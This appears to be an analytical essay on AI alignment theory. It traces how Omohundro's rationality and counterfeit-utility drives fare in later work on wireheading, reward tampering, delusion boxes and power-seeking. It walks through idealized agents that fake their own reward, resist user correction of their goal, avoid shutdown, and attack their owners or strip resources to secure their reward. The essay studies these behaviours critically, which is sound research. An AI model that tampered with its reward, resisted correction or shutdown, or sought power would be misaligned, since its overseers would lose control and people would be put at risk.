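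Another of Bostrom's examples, borrowed from the philosopher Derek Parfit, raises a similar problem. A man cares about his pains and pleasures in the normal way, except that he never cares what will happen to him on a future Tuesday. Bostrom says this man could have impeccable instrumental rationality. Yet on Monday he might pay a dollar to exchange a mild pain on Wednesday for agony on Tuesday afternoon. On Tuesday morning, when he cares about that afternoon, he might pay another dollar to change back, leaving him with the same mild pain and two dollars less. With foresight he could refuse the first exchange, or try on Monday to make it irreversible. His preferences on each day already form a consistent ranking, so a utility function for each day would not remove the conflict between days.

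Bostrom does say that an agent would value cognitive enhancement very highly if it had fairly unbounded goals and a chance to become the first superintelligence, which could let it shape the future as it likes. It would have little to fear from clever bookmakers, because nobody else would be as clever. Armstrong and colleagues, in *AI prediction case study 5*, thought the case for the rationality drive was strongest under heavy competition, which is roughly the opposite situation. The first superintelligence would still have Omohundro's other reason to remove inconsistencies, which is that they waste resources.

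### What happened to counterfeit utility

Bostrom's 2012 paper doesn't discuss wireheading or counterfeit utility. Its closest idea, goal-content integrity, concerns changes in what an agent wants, so it doesn't cover a chess robot that raises its own win counter.

Bostrom gives no reason for the omission. It may be that his imaginary agents all want something in the world, such as paperclips or a count of the grains of sand on Boracay. By Omohundro's argument, such agents have no use for a false measure of success. In another note, Bostrom describes an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could go on checking their number and quality indefinitely, acquiring more resources as it did so. Bostrom's point is that a modest goal can lead to unlimited resource acquisition. The checking also resembles the counterfeit-utility drive, though the agent is guarding only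 against its own mistakes and nobody is trying to fool it.

The other explanation is that fewer kinds of agents would have the counterfeit-utility drive than would have the goals on Bostrom's list. Both of Omohundro's chess robots have reasons to survive and to protect their hardware, but only the one that wants to win games would guard against a false count. That would be a good reason to leave the drive off a list of goals that nearly all agents share. Bostrom turned to reward-maximizing systems in a 2014 book, but it is unclear whether he had either explanation in mind in 2012.

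The efficiency drive described in 2007 can even make counterfeit utility attractive. According to the LessWrong Wiki, this drive will lead an AI to replace the physical events it desires with computer simulations as far as possible, because simulations use fewer resources. For a chess robot, a simulated win is a real win if its utility function counts any game, but counterfeit utility if the function counts only games against people. The efficiency drive doesn't determine which games count.

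Other writers turned Omohundro's prediction into an assumption. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) argued that human values are too complex to specify easily, by asking what an extremely powerful machine would do if it followed one moral theory or another to the letter. They say in a footnote that they mean a future AI whose utility function assigns value to states of affairs, not the reinforcement learning agents of their day, whose only goal is to maximize expected reward. Such an agent might wirehead, and might never become superintelligent, because it does not model itself and so can't protect or improve its own hardware.

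This restriction is reasonable for a chapter about moral theories. But whether an advanced AI would counterfeit its own success depends largely on which kind of agent it is, and the footnote limits the chapter to one kind. The reason for doubting that a reward maximizer could become superintelligent is also weak. An agent that doesn't model itself now might learn to, and wanting reward doesn't prevent it from representing its own hardware. A reward maximizer that understood where its reward came from would have a good reason to protect the machinery that delivers it.

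Wireheading and inconsistency both come up again in the chapter's main text, where the machine deals with the goals of others. If its task is to maximize pleasure, and pleasure means any reward signal, it could fill its surroundings with trillions of tiny minds, each driving its own signal as high as it can. If its task is to satisfy human desires, it faces people with incoherent preferences, like the choices in Allais's example. Muehlhauser and Helm argue that no world could satisfy such preferences, so the machine might do better to rewrite the people who have them. Neither case requires the machine to have Omohundro's drives, so a machine that never had to repair its own preferences could still rewrite people's.

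### Rationality as a starting point

The rationality drive also turned into an assumption. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, asked when a very powerful AI would choose conflict with people over cooperation. His answer depends on the expected utility of cooperating compared with that of successful and failed aggression. If an attack would succeed with probability p, an expected-utility maximizer attacks when

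p × U(success) + (1 − p) × U(failure) > U(cooperation).

For example, if success is worth 100 to the AI, failure 0 and cooperation 40, it attacks whenever its chance of success is above 40%. If people can easily give it most of what it wants, cooperation might be worth 95, and it would attack only if its chance were above 95%. Shulman suggests that if robustly safe AIs are infeasible, designers could still reduce the risk by building systems whose demands for resources are easy to satisfy. People could also credibly commit to narrowing the gap between what a threatening system would get from cooperating and what it would get from attacking successfully.

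Shulman's analysis requires an AI that already compares its options by expected utility. If the AI preferred success to cooperation, cooperation to failure, and failure to success, no three numbers could represent its preferences, and the inequality would not predict what the AI does. The analysis therefore uses the rationality drive's conclusion and gives no new evidence for it.

In his March 2008 talk, Omohundro credits Shulman with a case where an AI would deliberately change its utility function. It might add a term that values revenge, even at a loss to itself, and show the change to its rivals so that they believe its threats. Carrying out such a threat would look like a pure waste by the old utility function, so an observer who didn't know about the change could mistake a coherent agent for an inconsistent one.

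By 2014, Omohundro also started from a different premise. In the abstract of his article, he argues that designers will want to build approximately rational systems, which will then have the other drives. Omohundro (2013), *Autonomous systems will be approximately rational*, a post partly taken from a preprint of the article, gives the example of Iron Dome, Israel's missile-defence system. Each interception uses two $50,000 missiles, while the incoming missile may have cost a few hundred dollars and may be about to land in an empty field. The controller must compare the expected harm with the cost of firing. If, for example, an interception worked 90% of the time, it would be worth $100,000 only when the expected damage was above about $111,000. Omohundro argues that because lives depend on these decisions, the designers will want the controller to make them consistently, which means approximately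 maximizing an expected utility.

This argument avoids much of the trouble with the 2008 version because human engineers remove the inconsistencies, so the system doesn't have to notice them, want to remove them, or be able to rewrite its own code. But the designers of a missile controller, who want it to weigh missiles against damage consistently, have no obvious reason to give it preferences about anything else, and might well prefer that it had none. So this argument supports consistency only within a task, while the 2008 argument was about any choice a system might face.

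Omohundro's safety proposals also leave less room for the original drive. Omohundro (2013), in *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward*, compares developing AI to building a stone arch, which needs a wooden support until it is complete. He wants engineers to start with limited systems they can prove safe, then use these to build more powerful ones. The early systems would run only on specified hardware, use only specified resources, shut down reliably, and limit their own self-improvement. A system with limited self-improvement has little opportunity to remove its own inconsistencies, so its builders would have to supply most of its rationality.

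Omohundro (2013) still makes the older argument in *Rational agents have universal drives*, another post from the same preprint. The post groups the drives under self-protection, resource acquisition, efficiency and self-improvement. Under self-improvement, he says that systems "will work to become increasingly rational", because any irrationality is an opportunity for improvement. But he begins with a system that is already rational, and derives the drives from its attempt to maximize expected utility.

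Counterfeit utility disappeared more gradually. The abstract of a 2012 paper, as posted on the website of Omohundro's company, Self-Aware Systems, lists self-protection, resource acquisition, replication, goal preservation, efficiency and self-improvement. But in the paper itself, Omohundro still warns that counterfeit signals can fool the part of a system that measures utility, and he expects systems to guard against this. The 2013 post omits the warning. Its closest prediction is that systems will try to detect deception and defend themselves against manipulation by others, which does not cover a system fooling itself.

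The mathematics in the 2013 account of rational action makes this omission more important. At each time step the system receives a sensory input and chooses the action with the highest expected utility given its inputs so far. Its utility function, U(S₁, …, S_N), is defined over the whole sequence of inputs, from first to last. With ten possible inputs, ten possible actions and ten time steps, the direct calculation takes on the order of 10²¹ steps, so real systems have to approximate it.

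But the utility in this formula depends only on what the system senses, so an agent that followed it would have a reason to counterfeit its own inputs if it could. A missile controller whose utility came from radar readings of an empty sky could maximize that utility by feeding itself false readings while missiles landed. The formula leaves out Omohundro's 2008 remedy, a utility function about the world. He knew that the formula was a simplification, since he mentions "subtleties" when a system can sense and modify its own structure, and in 2012 he had noted that utility functions over states of the environment are often more natural for engineering.

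## 2011–2022: which idealized agents fake their own reward

Omohundro's 2013 formula closely resembles AIXI, an idealized agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter had devised some years earlier. AIXI assigns a probability to every computable environment it might be in and takes the action with the highest expected reward (Demski and Garrabrant, *Embedded Agency*, 2019). No real computer could run it, but theorists find it useful because nobody can blame its failures on a lack of intelligence. If AIXI or one of its variants fakes its reward, the cause must be how its designers defined its goal. According to the online article *Delusion Box*, the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued early on that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel instead of doing what its users were trying to train it to do.

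### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) gave agents of this kind a way to fake what they see by placing a "delusion box" between the environment and the agent's senses. At each step the agent outputs an action and a small program. The box runs the program on whatever the environment has produced, and the agent observes the result. The initial program passes everything through unchanged, but the agent can replace it with any other, so it can see whatever it likes. The box represents the many ways a capable agent could interfere with its own sensors or hardware in the real world.

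Ring and Orseau compared four agents, which differ only in their utility functions and in how they weight the future.

| Agent | What gives it utility | Uses the box? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reinforcement-learning | the reward number in each observation | yes |
| Goal-seeking | observations that match a goal, the sooner the better | yes |
| Prediction-seeking | predicting its next observation correctly | yes |
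| Knowledge-seeking | ruling out as many possible environments as it can | not consistently |

The argument about the reinforcement learner is short. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let P be the agent's probability that it has a delusion box, and r the average reward it expects if there is a box and it leaves it alone. Programming the box to show a constant reward of 1 is worth at least P. Leaving it alone is worth at most P × r + (1 − P). The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, when

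P > P × r + (1 − P), which simplifies to P > 1/(2 − r).

An agent that expects to earn half the maximum reward honestly will cheat by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists. One that expects to earn 90% of the maximum might not cheat until it is 91% sure.

The goal-seeking agent needs much less confidence, because its utility halves with every step of delay. If reaching the goal takes ten steps and faking the right observations takes three, it will use the box once P is above 2³⁻¹⁰, or 1/128. The prediction-seeking agent makes many mistakes in a complicated world, so it programs the box to produce monotonous observations. The knowledge-seeking agent mostly leaves the box alone, because it learns nothing about the environment behind the box from a sequence it wrote itself.

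Ring and Orseau present these results as "statements" supported by "arguments", and give proofs only where they can. Their statement about the knowledge-seeking agent applies only to an optimal version that already knows its environment, though they expect a learning version to behave similarly. They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best design for a general AI. This recommendation seems weak to me because it relies on a single virtue, and an agent that never deceives itself could still do terrible things to people to learn from them.

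Their results don't contradict Omohundro, because none of the four agents values real events. The goal-seeking agent comes closest, but its goal depends only on its observations, so it is like a chess robot whose only goal is a high win counter.

### Utility over histories and over models

At the same 2011 conference, Daniel Dewey presented *Learning What to Value*. He argued that a reinforcement learner in the real world has only one goal, to maximize its expected reward, and that designers can't make that goal match human goals once the agent has other ways to get the reward. His first alternative was to define utility over the agent's whole history of actions and observations.

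Suppose an agent programs the delusion box to show success and then sees success. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent would count this as reaching its goal, since it considers only what it saw. A utility function over the whole history can give the same episode a value of zero, because the history includes the agent's action of programming the box.

Writing such a function by hand would mean assigning a value to every possible history. Dewey therefore also proposed a value learner, which starts out unsure which utility function is the right one. It chooses the action a that maximizes

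Σ P(h | a) × Σ P(U | h) × U(h),

where the first sum is over possible histories h and the second over candidate utility functions U. The term P(U | h) is the probability that U is the right function, given everything in the history. The designer has to supply the rule behind that term, which amounts to saying what counts as evidence about values.

A poor rule for inferring what an owner wants would make counterfeiting possible again. If the rule treats her saying "that will do" as evidence that she only wanted the easy half of a job, the agent has a reason to get her to say it, if necessary by pestering her until she gives up.

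Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin, offered a different reply in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012). His agent first infers a model of its environment from its history, and then calculates utility from the model. In simplified form,

u(h) = Σ P(s | h) × U(s), summed over the possible states s of the environment.

An agent that tapes a picture of a diamond over its camera knows it did so. Its model of the world includes the picture, but the goal area in the model is still empty and the picture has no utility. Hibbard worked through two examples, and Everitt and colleagues later noted that he had explained only for specific cases how the idea defeats the delusion box.

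An obvious objection is that the agent's model could be wrong. Hibbard responds in a short online note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, that an agent with an inaccurate model will have simpler and more serious problems than wireheading. For example, he might shoot himself in the head if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer. This is a good answer for crude errors, but a model could be accurate about pistols, and about nearly everything else an agent needs to survive, and still be wrong about the one thing its utility function refers to.

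The designer also has to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so a description of a diamond must match some structure in a model nobody has seen yet. Human values are even harder to describe. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014) concludes that people can't adequately describe their values with any set of rules, and that machines should learn them statistically instead.

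An agent that learns human values could raise its own utility by changing the people it learns from. Hibbard proposes a utility function that evaluates outcomes at one time from the perspective of humans at another. If the agent has to use the values people held before it could influence them, it gains nothing by making people easier to please. But it might also ignore people who change their minds for good reasons.

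### Was the problem solved?

Many writers thought that a sufficiently intelligent machine would refuse to wirehead. Tomasik (2014) gives a clear version of the argument, which depends on which utility function the agent uses to evaluate an action. If it uses the one it will have after acting, it can rewrite that function to give the highest possible value to whatever it just did. If it uses the one it has before acting, it will refuse to wirehead, for the same reason as Omohundro's chess robot. Tomasik calls his argument speculative and says he has heard of actual AIs that wireheaded themselves.

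Yampolskiy knew of this common opinion and still concluded that wireheading was an unsolved problem for rational, self-improving machines above a certain level of ability. He reviewed several proposed solutions and found ways around them:

- Designers could hide or encrypt the reward function. This would probably work on a weak system, but a superintelligent one might break in, get a third party to do it, or put pressure on the designers.
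- The reward function could reset itself a short time after any change. The agent could then make one temporary change after another.
- Designers could adjust the reward so that the agent doesn't care whether a particular event happens, an idea from Stuart Armstrong. The agent might still get around this indirectly or through someone else.

These objections all concern an agent that wants to fake its reward and has to get past a safeguard. They don't show that Tomasik's second kind of agent would want to fake its reward. Yampolskiy himself reports that researchers expected agents with utility functions over the real world to be more resilient.

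His point about ontological crises is a bigger problem for them. An agent's concepts can change as it learns, and a utility function written in the old concepts may no longer fit the new ones. A clever agent might even change its concepts on purpose to disable part of its reward. So Yampolskiy's verdict seems right about the engineering, since nobody knew how to build an agent that reliably cared about the world, but it is not much of an argument against Omohundro's claim about how such an agent would behave.

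Yampolskiy also writes that the reinforcement learner will use the delusion box to modify its code, but in Ring and Orseau's setup the box changes only what the agent observes. Changes to code and changes to observations need different remedies.

### Tampering with the function or with its inputs

Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering with the reward function from tampering with its input. Tampering with the function includes rewriting it and influencing the feedback that trains it. For example, a particular sequence of moves in some versions of Super Mario triggers a bug that lets the player run arbitrary code, which a capable agent might use to set its own score. Input tampering leaves the function unchanged. In their hypothetical example, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to be at its destination, and stops driving.

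Causal influence diagrams help identify which agents have a reason to tamper with their reward. Squares represent the agent's decisions, diamonds represent what it is trying to maximize, and circles represent everything else. Most arrows run from causes to effects, while dotted arrows show what the agent knows when it decides. Influencing something can be an instrumental goal only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from a decision to a reward. If there is no such path, the agent has no reason to tamper with that thing, but a path shows only that it might have a reason.

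At time k, a standard reinforcement learner maximizes the expected value of

Σ R(S_t; Θ_t), summed over the remaining time steps t = k + 1, …, m.

Here S_t is the state of the world at time t, and Θ_t stands for the settings of the reward function at that time. The agent can affect its reward by changing the world, which is what the designer wants, or by changing the settings.

The remedy is to evaluate every future state by the settings in force now:

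Σ R(S_t; Θ_k), summed over the same time steps.

Changing this one subscript prevents the agent from raising the total by altering later settings. Everitt and colleagues call this current-RF (reward function) optimization. They trace it to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who ran into the problem while designing programs that could rewrite all of their own code. Current-RF optimization is also a precise form of Tomasik's advice to evaluate an action before taking it.

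For example, suppose a robot's reward is the number of diamonds in the goal area, D, plus a bonus, b, stored in its memory and currently set to zero. The robot has time for one action. It can try to fetch a diamond, which works nine times out of ten, or it can set b to 10.

| What the robot maximizes | Fetch a diamond | Change the bonus | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected reward: D plus the new bonus | 0.9 + 0 = 0.9 | 0 + 10 = 10 | change the bonus |
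| Expected utility over world states: D | 0.9 | 0 | fetch |
| Current reward function: D plus the old bonus | 0.9 + 0 = 0.9 | 0 + 0 = 0 | fetch |

The last two rows agree because the current reward function, with its bonus of zero, counts nothing except diamonds.

Suppose the robot's second option is instead to tape a picture of ten diamonds over its camera, and its reward function counts the diamonds the camera shows. Taping up the picture doesn't change the function, so evaluating the options with the current function makes no difference. The robot expects a reward of 10 from the picture and 0.9 from fetching the diamond, so it chooses the picture. A robot with a utility function over world states would still fetch the diamond, as long as its model correctly represented the picture as a picture.

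Everitt and colleagues discuss two remedies for this second problem. One is a reward function that has access to the whole history and gives reward only while the agent follows a particular course of action. In their small grid, that course is one step up, then steps to the right, then stopping. This proves a solution exists, but a designer who already knew the right moves could program them directly.

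The other remedy is Hibbard's, which they describe as basing reward on the agent's beliefs. It works only if the reward function can decode those beliefs, and learning can change how the agent encodes them. One model might represent 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), while a later model represents it as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function still using the old encoding would then encourage the opposite behaviour.

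### Refusing to cheat and refusing correction

An agent that evaluates the future by its current reward function may also try to stop anyone else from changing that function. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a version of their rocks-and-diamonds grid where the reward function initially rewards rocks by mistake. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the function to reward diamonds. The agent can also walk around the user, or step on tiles that change the function.

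| Design | What it does in the grid |
| --- | --- |
| Standard reinforcement learner | makes both rocks and diamonds pay, then collects both |
| Uses its current function and plans for later changes to it | avoids the user and the tiles, and collects rocks |
| Uses its current function and plans as if it will never change | doesn't avoid the user or use the tiles, and ends up collecting diamonds |
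| Tries to learn the function the user intends | goes to the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |
| Uses the function it would have had after following a safe, fixed policy | works out that this function pays for diamonds, and collects them |

The agent in the second row is the one Omohundro described. It won't fake its success or let the user correct its goal, because either would lead its future self to collect fewer rocks. In his 2008 paper, refusing counterfeit utility and preserving the utility function seemed to go together. A designer can separate them, as in the third row, where the agent has no reason either to change its reward function or to stop the user from changing it.

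It does this by planning each step on the false assumption that it will always pursue its current goal, even if the user is about to correct it. It also won't protect its reward function from accidents, so Everitt and colleagues say the choice between the two designs depends on whether protection or correction matters more.

All of this depends on assumptions about the environment, including that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's own actions. If other parties can read the function, the agent may want to change it to convince them that it will cooperate, much as the AI in Shulman's example could benefit from adding a desire for revenge. Agents designed to learn from the user may want information badly enough to get it by forceful interrogation.

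For each kind of tampering, Everitt and colleagues found at least one design principle that removes the incentive to tamper under stated assumptions. They left open how to specify a good reward function and how to turn the principles into practical algorithms. Their results therefore support Omohundro's prediction only for agents built in certain ways.

### Why an agent that fakes its reward could still be dangerous

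Some people expect a machine that wireheads, or produces its own reward, to lose interest in everything else. If they are right, wireheading would make an AI harmless, but, as Yampolskiy points out, nobody would have a reason to pay for one.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that an AI that fakes its own reward could still have much the same reasons to acquire resources as one that wanted paperclips. He imagined an AI whose final goal is to maximize its future reward signal, and which short-circuits the reward pathway to hold the signal at its maximum. It would still care how long the signal will last and how likely something is to interrupt it, so it would benefit from more hardware, better defences and fewer potential enemies.

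Ring and Orseau had reached a more formal version of this conclusion in 2011. In the second half of their paper, the environment can read and rewrite the agent's code, so the agent can in effect die. In a simplified case, the reinforcement learner either stays as it is or becomes a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and gets no reward. With a delusion box, the optimal agent can get the maximum reward at every step for as long as it keeps its original code, so it behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to survive.

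The reinforcement-learning agent can fix its reward at 1 and still watch for threats, because reward is only one part of what it observes. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace everything they observe with fake data, which makes survival harder. Ring and Orseau suggest that the goal-seeking agent might seek safety first, by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats, and then use the delusion box.

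Yampolskiy's list of dangers includes an AI that subdues or kills everyone to secure its reward channel, and another that turns the matter of the universe into memory so that it can store an ever larger number as its reward. A designer could prevent the second by capping the reward, but this wouldn't prevent the first, since an agent already getting the maximum reward can still want to keep getting it.

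An agent that fakes its own reward has more reason to attack its owners the further ahead it plans. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 every year and has a 1% chance each year of being switched off. If it attacks its owners, it has a 90% chance of success, which would halve the yearly risk. Failure would end its reward immediately. If the agent counts all future years equally, its expected reward is about 100 if it leaves its owners alone and about 0.9 × 200 = 180 if it attacks. If it counts only the next year, the figures are 0.99 and about 0.90. So it attacks only if it plans far ahead, even though it fakes its reward equally well in both cases.

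### When the agent has to learn what its goal is

In these examples the agent wants reward because its designers defined it that way. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) extends the argument to an agent that must infer its goal from what it observes. When people send it a large reward, they mean that something about the world is satisfactory. The agent may instead conclude that people are satisfied by the reward being sent, and no observation can refute this.

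Their main illustration is a box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how well the world is going. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as reward. The agent might suppose that its goal is a high number on the box, or that its goal is a high number in front of the camera. Everything it has seen so far fits both hypotheses. It can test them by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it up to the camera. If the reward goes to 1, the agent has learned that the number on the box doesn't matter.

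Punishing the agent for this wouldn't teach it the intended goal, because the punishment also arrives as a number through the reward channel and so fits the hypothesis that only the number matters. The agent could reasonably conclude that it should prevent people from interfering next time.

The argument rests on several assumptions, which in simplified form are:

- The agent is at least as good as a person at coming up with hypotheses about its environment.
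- It understands the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts rationally on that understanding.
- It has no strong initial bias toward the hypothesis its designers intended.
- It can test the two hypotheses cheaply.
- It has a wide enough range of actions that it can probably achieve anything that theory doesn't rule out.
- It is likely to beat a less capable opponent in any contest that it is possible to win.

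The first four assumptions explain why the agent would interfere with its reward, and the last two why people might be unable to stop it. The assumption about a wide range of actions fails for an AI that can take only a few simple ones, as Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* points out, but internet access could give an advanced AI many complicated ones. In an article on The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter conclude that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learner would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. An agent can almost always use more energy to make its reward slightly more secure, and people need some of that energy to grow food.

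The assumption about bias can be disputed, because designers might build in a preference for the intended hypothesis even though rewards can't distinguish it from the other. Hibbard tried to do this with his utility functions, and some of Everitt and colleagues' designs also avoid treating the observed reward as the goal. If such methods work for the goals people care about, the conclusion doesn't apply to agents that use them. But designers would still have to describe those goals well enough, a problem Hibbard had only partly solved.

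Designers could also limit how the agent plans. Cohen and colleagues discuss five approaches and their main concerns about each. A myopic agent considers only the near future, which removes much of the benefit of securing its reward, as in the example of the two attackers. An imitator copies what people do. A quantilizer picks at random from the better actions in a trusted set instead of always taking the best one, so it is less likely to settle on an extreme plan. A risk-averse agent may avoid experiments that could go badly. Inverse reinforcement learning infers people's goals from their behaviour, without requiring them to send a reward. Several of these approaches probably make the agent safer by making it less capable, and a developer under competitive pressure might not accept the loss of capability.

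A more basic objection is that an agent trained with reward need not care about reward. The Hear This Idea podcast page *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* lists this among the questions Cohen discussed, along with an analogy to evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but people ended up wanting friendship, art and sex with birth control. Tomasik had made the same observation about people in 2014. The analogy shows that training can produce goals other than the one it selects for. It doesn't show that those goals will refer to what the designers wanted, and some people do seek reward directly by taking drugs.

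## 2016–2026: what arguments from power assume about the two drives

An AI that fakes its own reward may still want more hardware and fewer enemies, so that nobody interrupts it. Arguments from power generalize this point. Their main premise is that many different goals give an agent reason to gain or keep power, so an AI could be dangerous even if nobody knows exactly what it wants.

This premise and the two drives, rationality and counterfeit utility, do little to support each other. The first formal versions assume an agent that already maximizes expected utility, which is what the rationality drive was supposed to predict. They also don't distinguish what the agent values from what it measures, so it has nothing to counterfeit. In later versions, agents still tend to seek power even though they aren't assumed to maximize expected utility.

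### A universe made of bits

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, built a mathematical model of Omohundro's thesis. The model's universe is divided into separate regions, and the agent's resources determine what it can do in each one. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it assigns to each region's final state, and it follows whichever feasible strategy gives the highest total.

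Their main theorem is about a region the agent doesn't care about. Suppose the agent can extract resources there without a lasting loss, as when solar panels generate at least as much energy as it took to build them. Suppose also that these resources would let it do better elsewhere than it could without them. Then every optimal strategy interferes with the region. The same is true if the agent cares about the region a little, as long as the gain elsewhere is larger than anything it could lose there.

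In their toy example, each region is a row of bits, and the agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it values. It can burn a bit, which yields one unit of energy and leaves a permanent X, or spend one unit to flip a bit. With two regions of four bits each, the result might look like this:

| | Region where people live | Region the agent values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 1 0 1 1 | 0 0 0 0 |
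| After the optimal strategy | X X X X | 1 1 1 1 |

The agent has nothing against people who liked the pattern 1011. It needed four units of energy, and they were living on them.

The model assumes the result that the rationality drive is supposed to produce, because it defines the agent as whatever picks the best strategy. If the agent's preferences among three final states were circular, there might be no best strategy, and then nothing would fit the definition. The agent also stands outside the universe it acts on, so no bit represents its program and it cannot repair itself. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call this separation unsatisfactory. They leave the rationality drive to future research, suggesting that a model of agents with limited computing power might reveal further convergent goals, including incentives to become more rational.

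Counterfeit utility can't occur in this universe either, because the utility function depends directly on the bits. If someone added another row of bits as a scoreboard for the agent's success, an agent that valued the original 1s would burn the scoreboard whenever it needed energy. An agent that valued the scoreboard would fill it with 1s, burning the other rows for the energy to do so. Only the second agent resembles Omohundro's chess robot with the win counter, but both would strip the region where people live if they needed the energy.

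The rationality drive matters more to one of the remedies. Benson-Tilsen and Soares see two ways to avoid the danger: choose the utility function very carefully, or don't build powerful maximizers. One alternative to a maximizer is a satisficer, which accepts any plan that passes some threshold. But if Omohundro is right, a self-modifying satisficer will tend to become a maximizer. Benson-Tilsen and Soares add that a satisficer could also pass its threshold by building a second, powerful agent to pursue the goal. Someone who rejects the rationality drive can still accept their theorem, and has one less reason to doubt this remedy.

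### Why most goals favour keeping options open

Benson-Tilsen and Soares showed that agents with many different utility functions would take useful resources. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked more generally what most goals have in common in a given environment. A policy is a rule that selects an action in each state, and an optimal policy maximizes expected reward. The following graph is simpler than the one in their paper but works the same way.

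```
start -- left ---> A (stay there)

start -- right --> fork ---> B (stay there)
                        ---> C (stay there)
```

The agent maximizes its average reward in the long run, so only the ending it reaches matters. Rewards of 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to the three endings in six ways. In two of them A has the 3 and the agent should go left, and in the other four it should go right.

The general proof uses the same kind of swap. Whenever a reward function makes left the better choice, swapping the rewards of A and B produces one that makes right better. Left therefore cannot be the better choice under more than half of the rearrangements of any reward function. Similar reasoning applies whenever the options on one side include a copy of the options on the other.

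Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it by the reward an optimal agent could get from a state, averaged over many reward functions. If each ending's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent at A can expect a reward of 1/2. An agent at the fork can expect 2/3, because it can choose the larger of two such numbers. An agent that goes right is therefore seeking power. Being switched off is like going left, because it leads to a single state with no way out. In Pac-Man, an agent that runs into a ghost can reach only the "game over" screen, while one that stays alive can still reach thousands of other outcomes.

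An optimal policy is coherent by definition, since it maximizes an expected total or average of reward. Turner and colleagues chose such policies as a "reasonable formalization" of highly intelligent agents, which is close to assuming that the rationality drive has already made those agents coherent. No reward function can represent circular preferences, so the theorem doesn't cover agents that have them and can't be used to predict whether they would become coherent.

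The set-up also excludes both ways of faking reward that Everitt and colleagues distinguished. The environment consists of states, actions and the probabilities of moving between states, and the theorists add a reward function afterwards, from outside. No action can rewrite that function, so the agent can't tamper with it. The agent also always knows which state it is in, so it can't tamper with the function's inputs by fooling its own senses. If one added a state in which somebody has altered a reward counter, whatever the reward function assigned to that state would be the agent's true reward, and there would be no way to mark it as fake in the mathematics.

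Turner and colleagues list other limits. Their theorems cover only optimal policies in finite, fully observable environments, and real learned policies are rarely optimal. Designers also don't pick reward functions at random, though it may still be hard to find one that gives no bad incentive to seek power. Seeking power sometimes doesn't help, since going through a state with many options may be a worse way to reach most of the final states an agent could want.

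### Does power-seeking need coherence?

The most important of these limits for the rationality drive is optimality, because if the result needed it, evidence of incoherence in real AI systems would also be evidence against power-seeking. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, replaced it with a weaker condition. A decision procedure has settings, such as a utility function, and it is retargetable if changing the settings can redirect its choice from one set of outcomes to another. If every setting that leads to the smaller set has *n* distinct rearrangements that lead to the larger one, then at least *n* times as many settings favour the larger set. (Different original settings must also lead to different rearrangements, so that nothing gets counted twice.)

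In the paper's version of Pac-Man, the agent can die, reach a cherry or reach an apple. The utilities 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways. For each decision rule, the table shows how many of these assignments make survival more likely and how many make death more likely.

| Decision rule | Survival likelier | Death likelier | Equal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choose the highest utility | 4 | 2 | 0 |
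| Choose the lowest utility | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Choose at random, strongly favouring higher utilities | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Choose at random among outcomes worth at least 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Choose at random, ignoring utility | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Ignore utility; die if the setting is 1, survive if it is 2 to 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Always choose death | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The second rule isn't much of a departure from coherence, because minimizing a utility function is the same as maximizing its negative. The third and fourth rules depart further because they don't maximize anything, but they still use the expected utility of each option. Turner and Tadepalli prove that any procedure whose choices depend only on expected utilities has the tendency. Quantilizers also have it, at least when the trusted set they pick from treats all the options equally. The sixth rule uses a number from 1 to 6 instead of a utility function.

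The result can hold even when preferences are circular. A Pac-Man might prefer the cherry to the apple, the apple to death, and death to the cherry. If it compares two outcomes and then compares the winner with the third, the outcome it considers last always wins. For example, if death comes last, the cherry beats the apple and then loses to death. Death comes last in two of the six possible orders, so Pac-Man survives in the other four, as often as the maximizer does. The order of comparison is the setting here, and changing it can change the choice.

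Conversely, an agent that follows the last rule in the table always chooses death. It is coherent, because a utility function that ranks death highest describes its choices, but it never keeps its options open. So coherence is neither necessary nor sufficient for the tendency that Turner and Tadepalli describe.

An agent does need some consistency to carry out a long plan. Turner and Tadepalli's larger example is Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player explores a temple full of traps and treasure. Suppose an agent's reward depends on the items it is carrying at the end. If it stays in the first room because it values the key there more than a sword several rooms away, swapping the two values should make it go and get the sword. To get there, it must still want the sword when it reaches the second room. But this requirement is much weaker than the four von Neumann-Morgenstern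 axioms, which apply to every possible choice, not only to those the agent makes while carrying out its plan.

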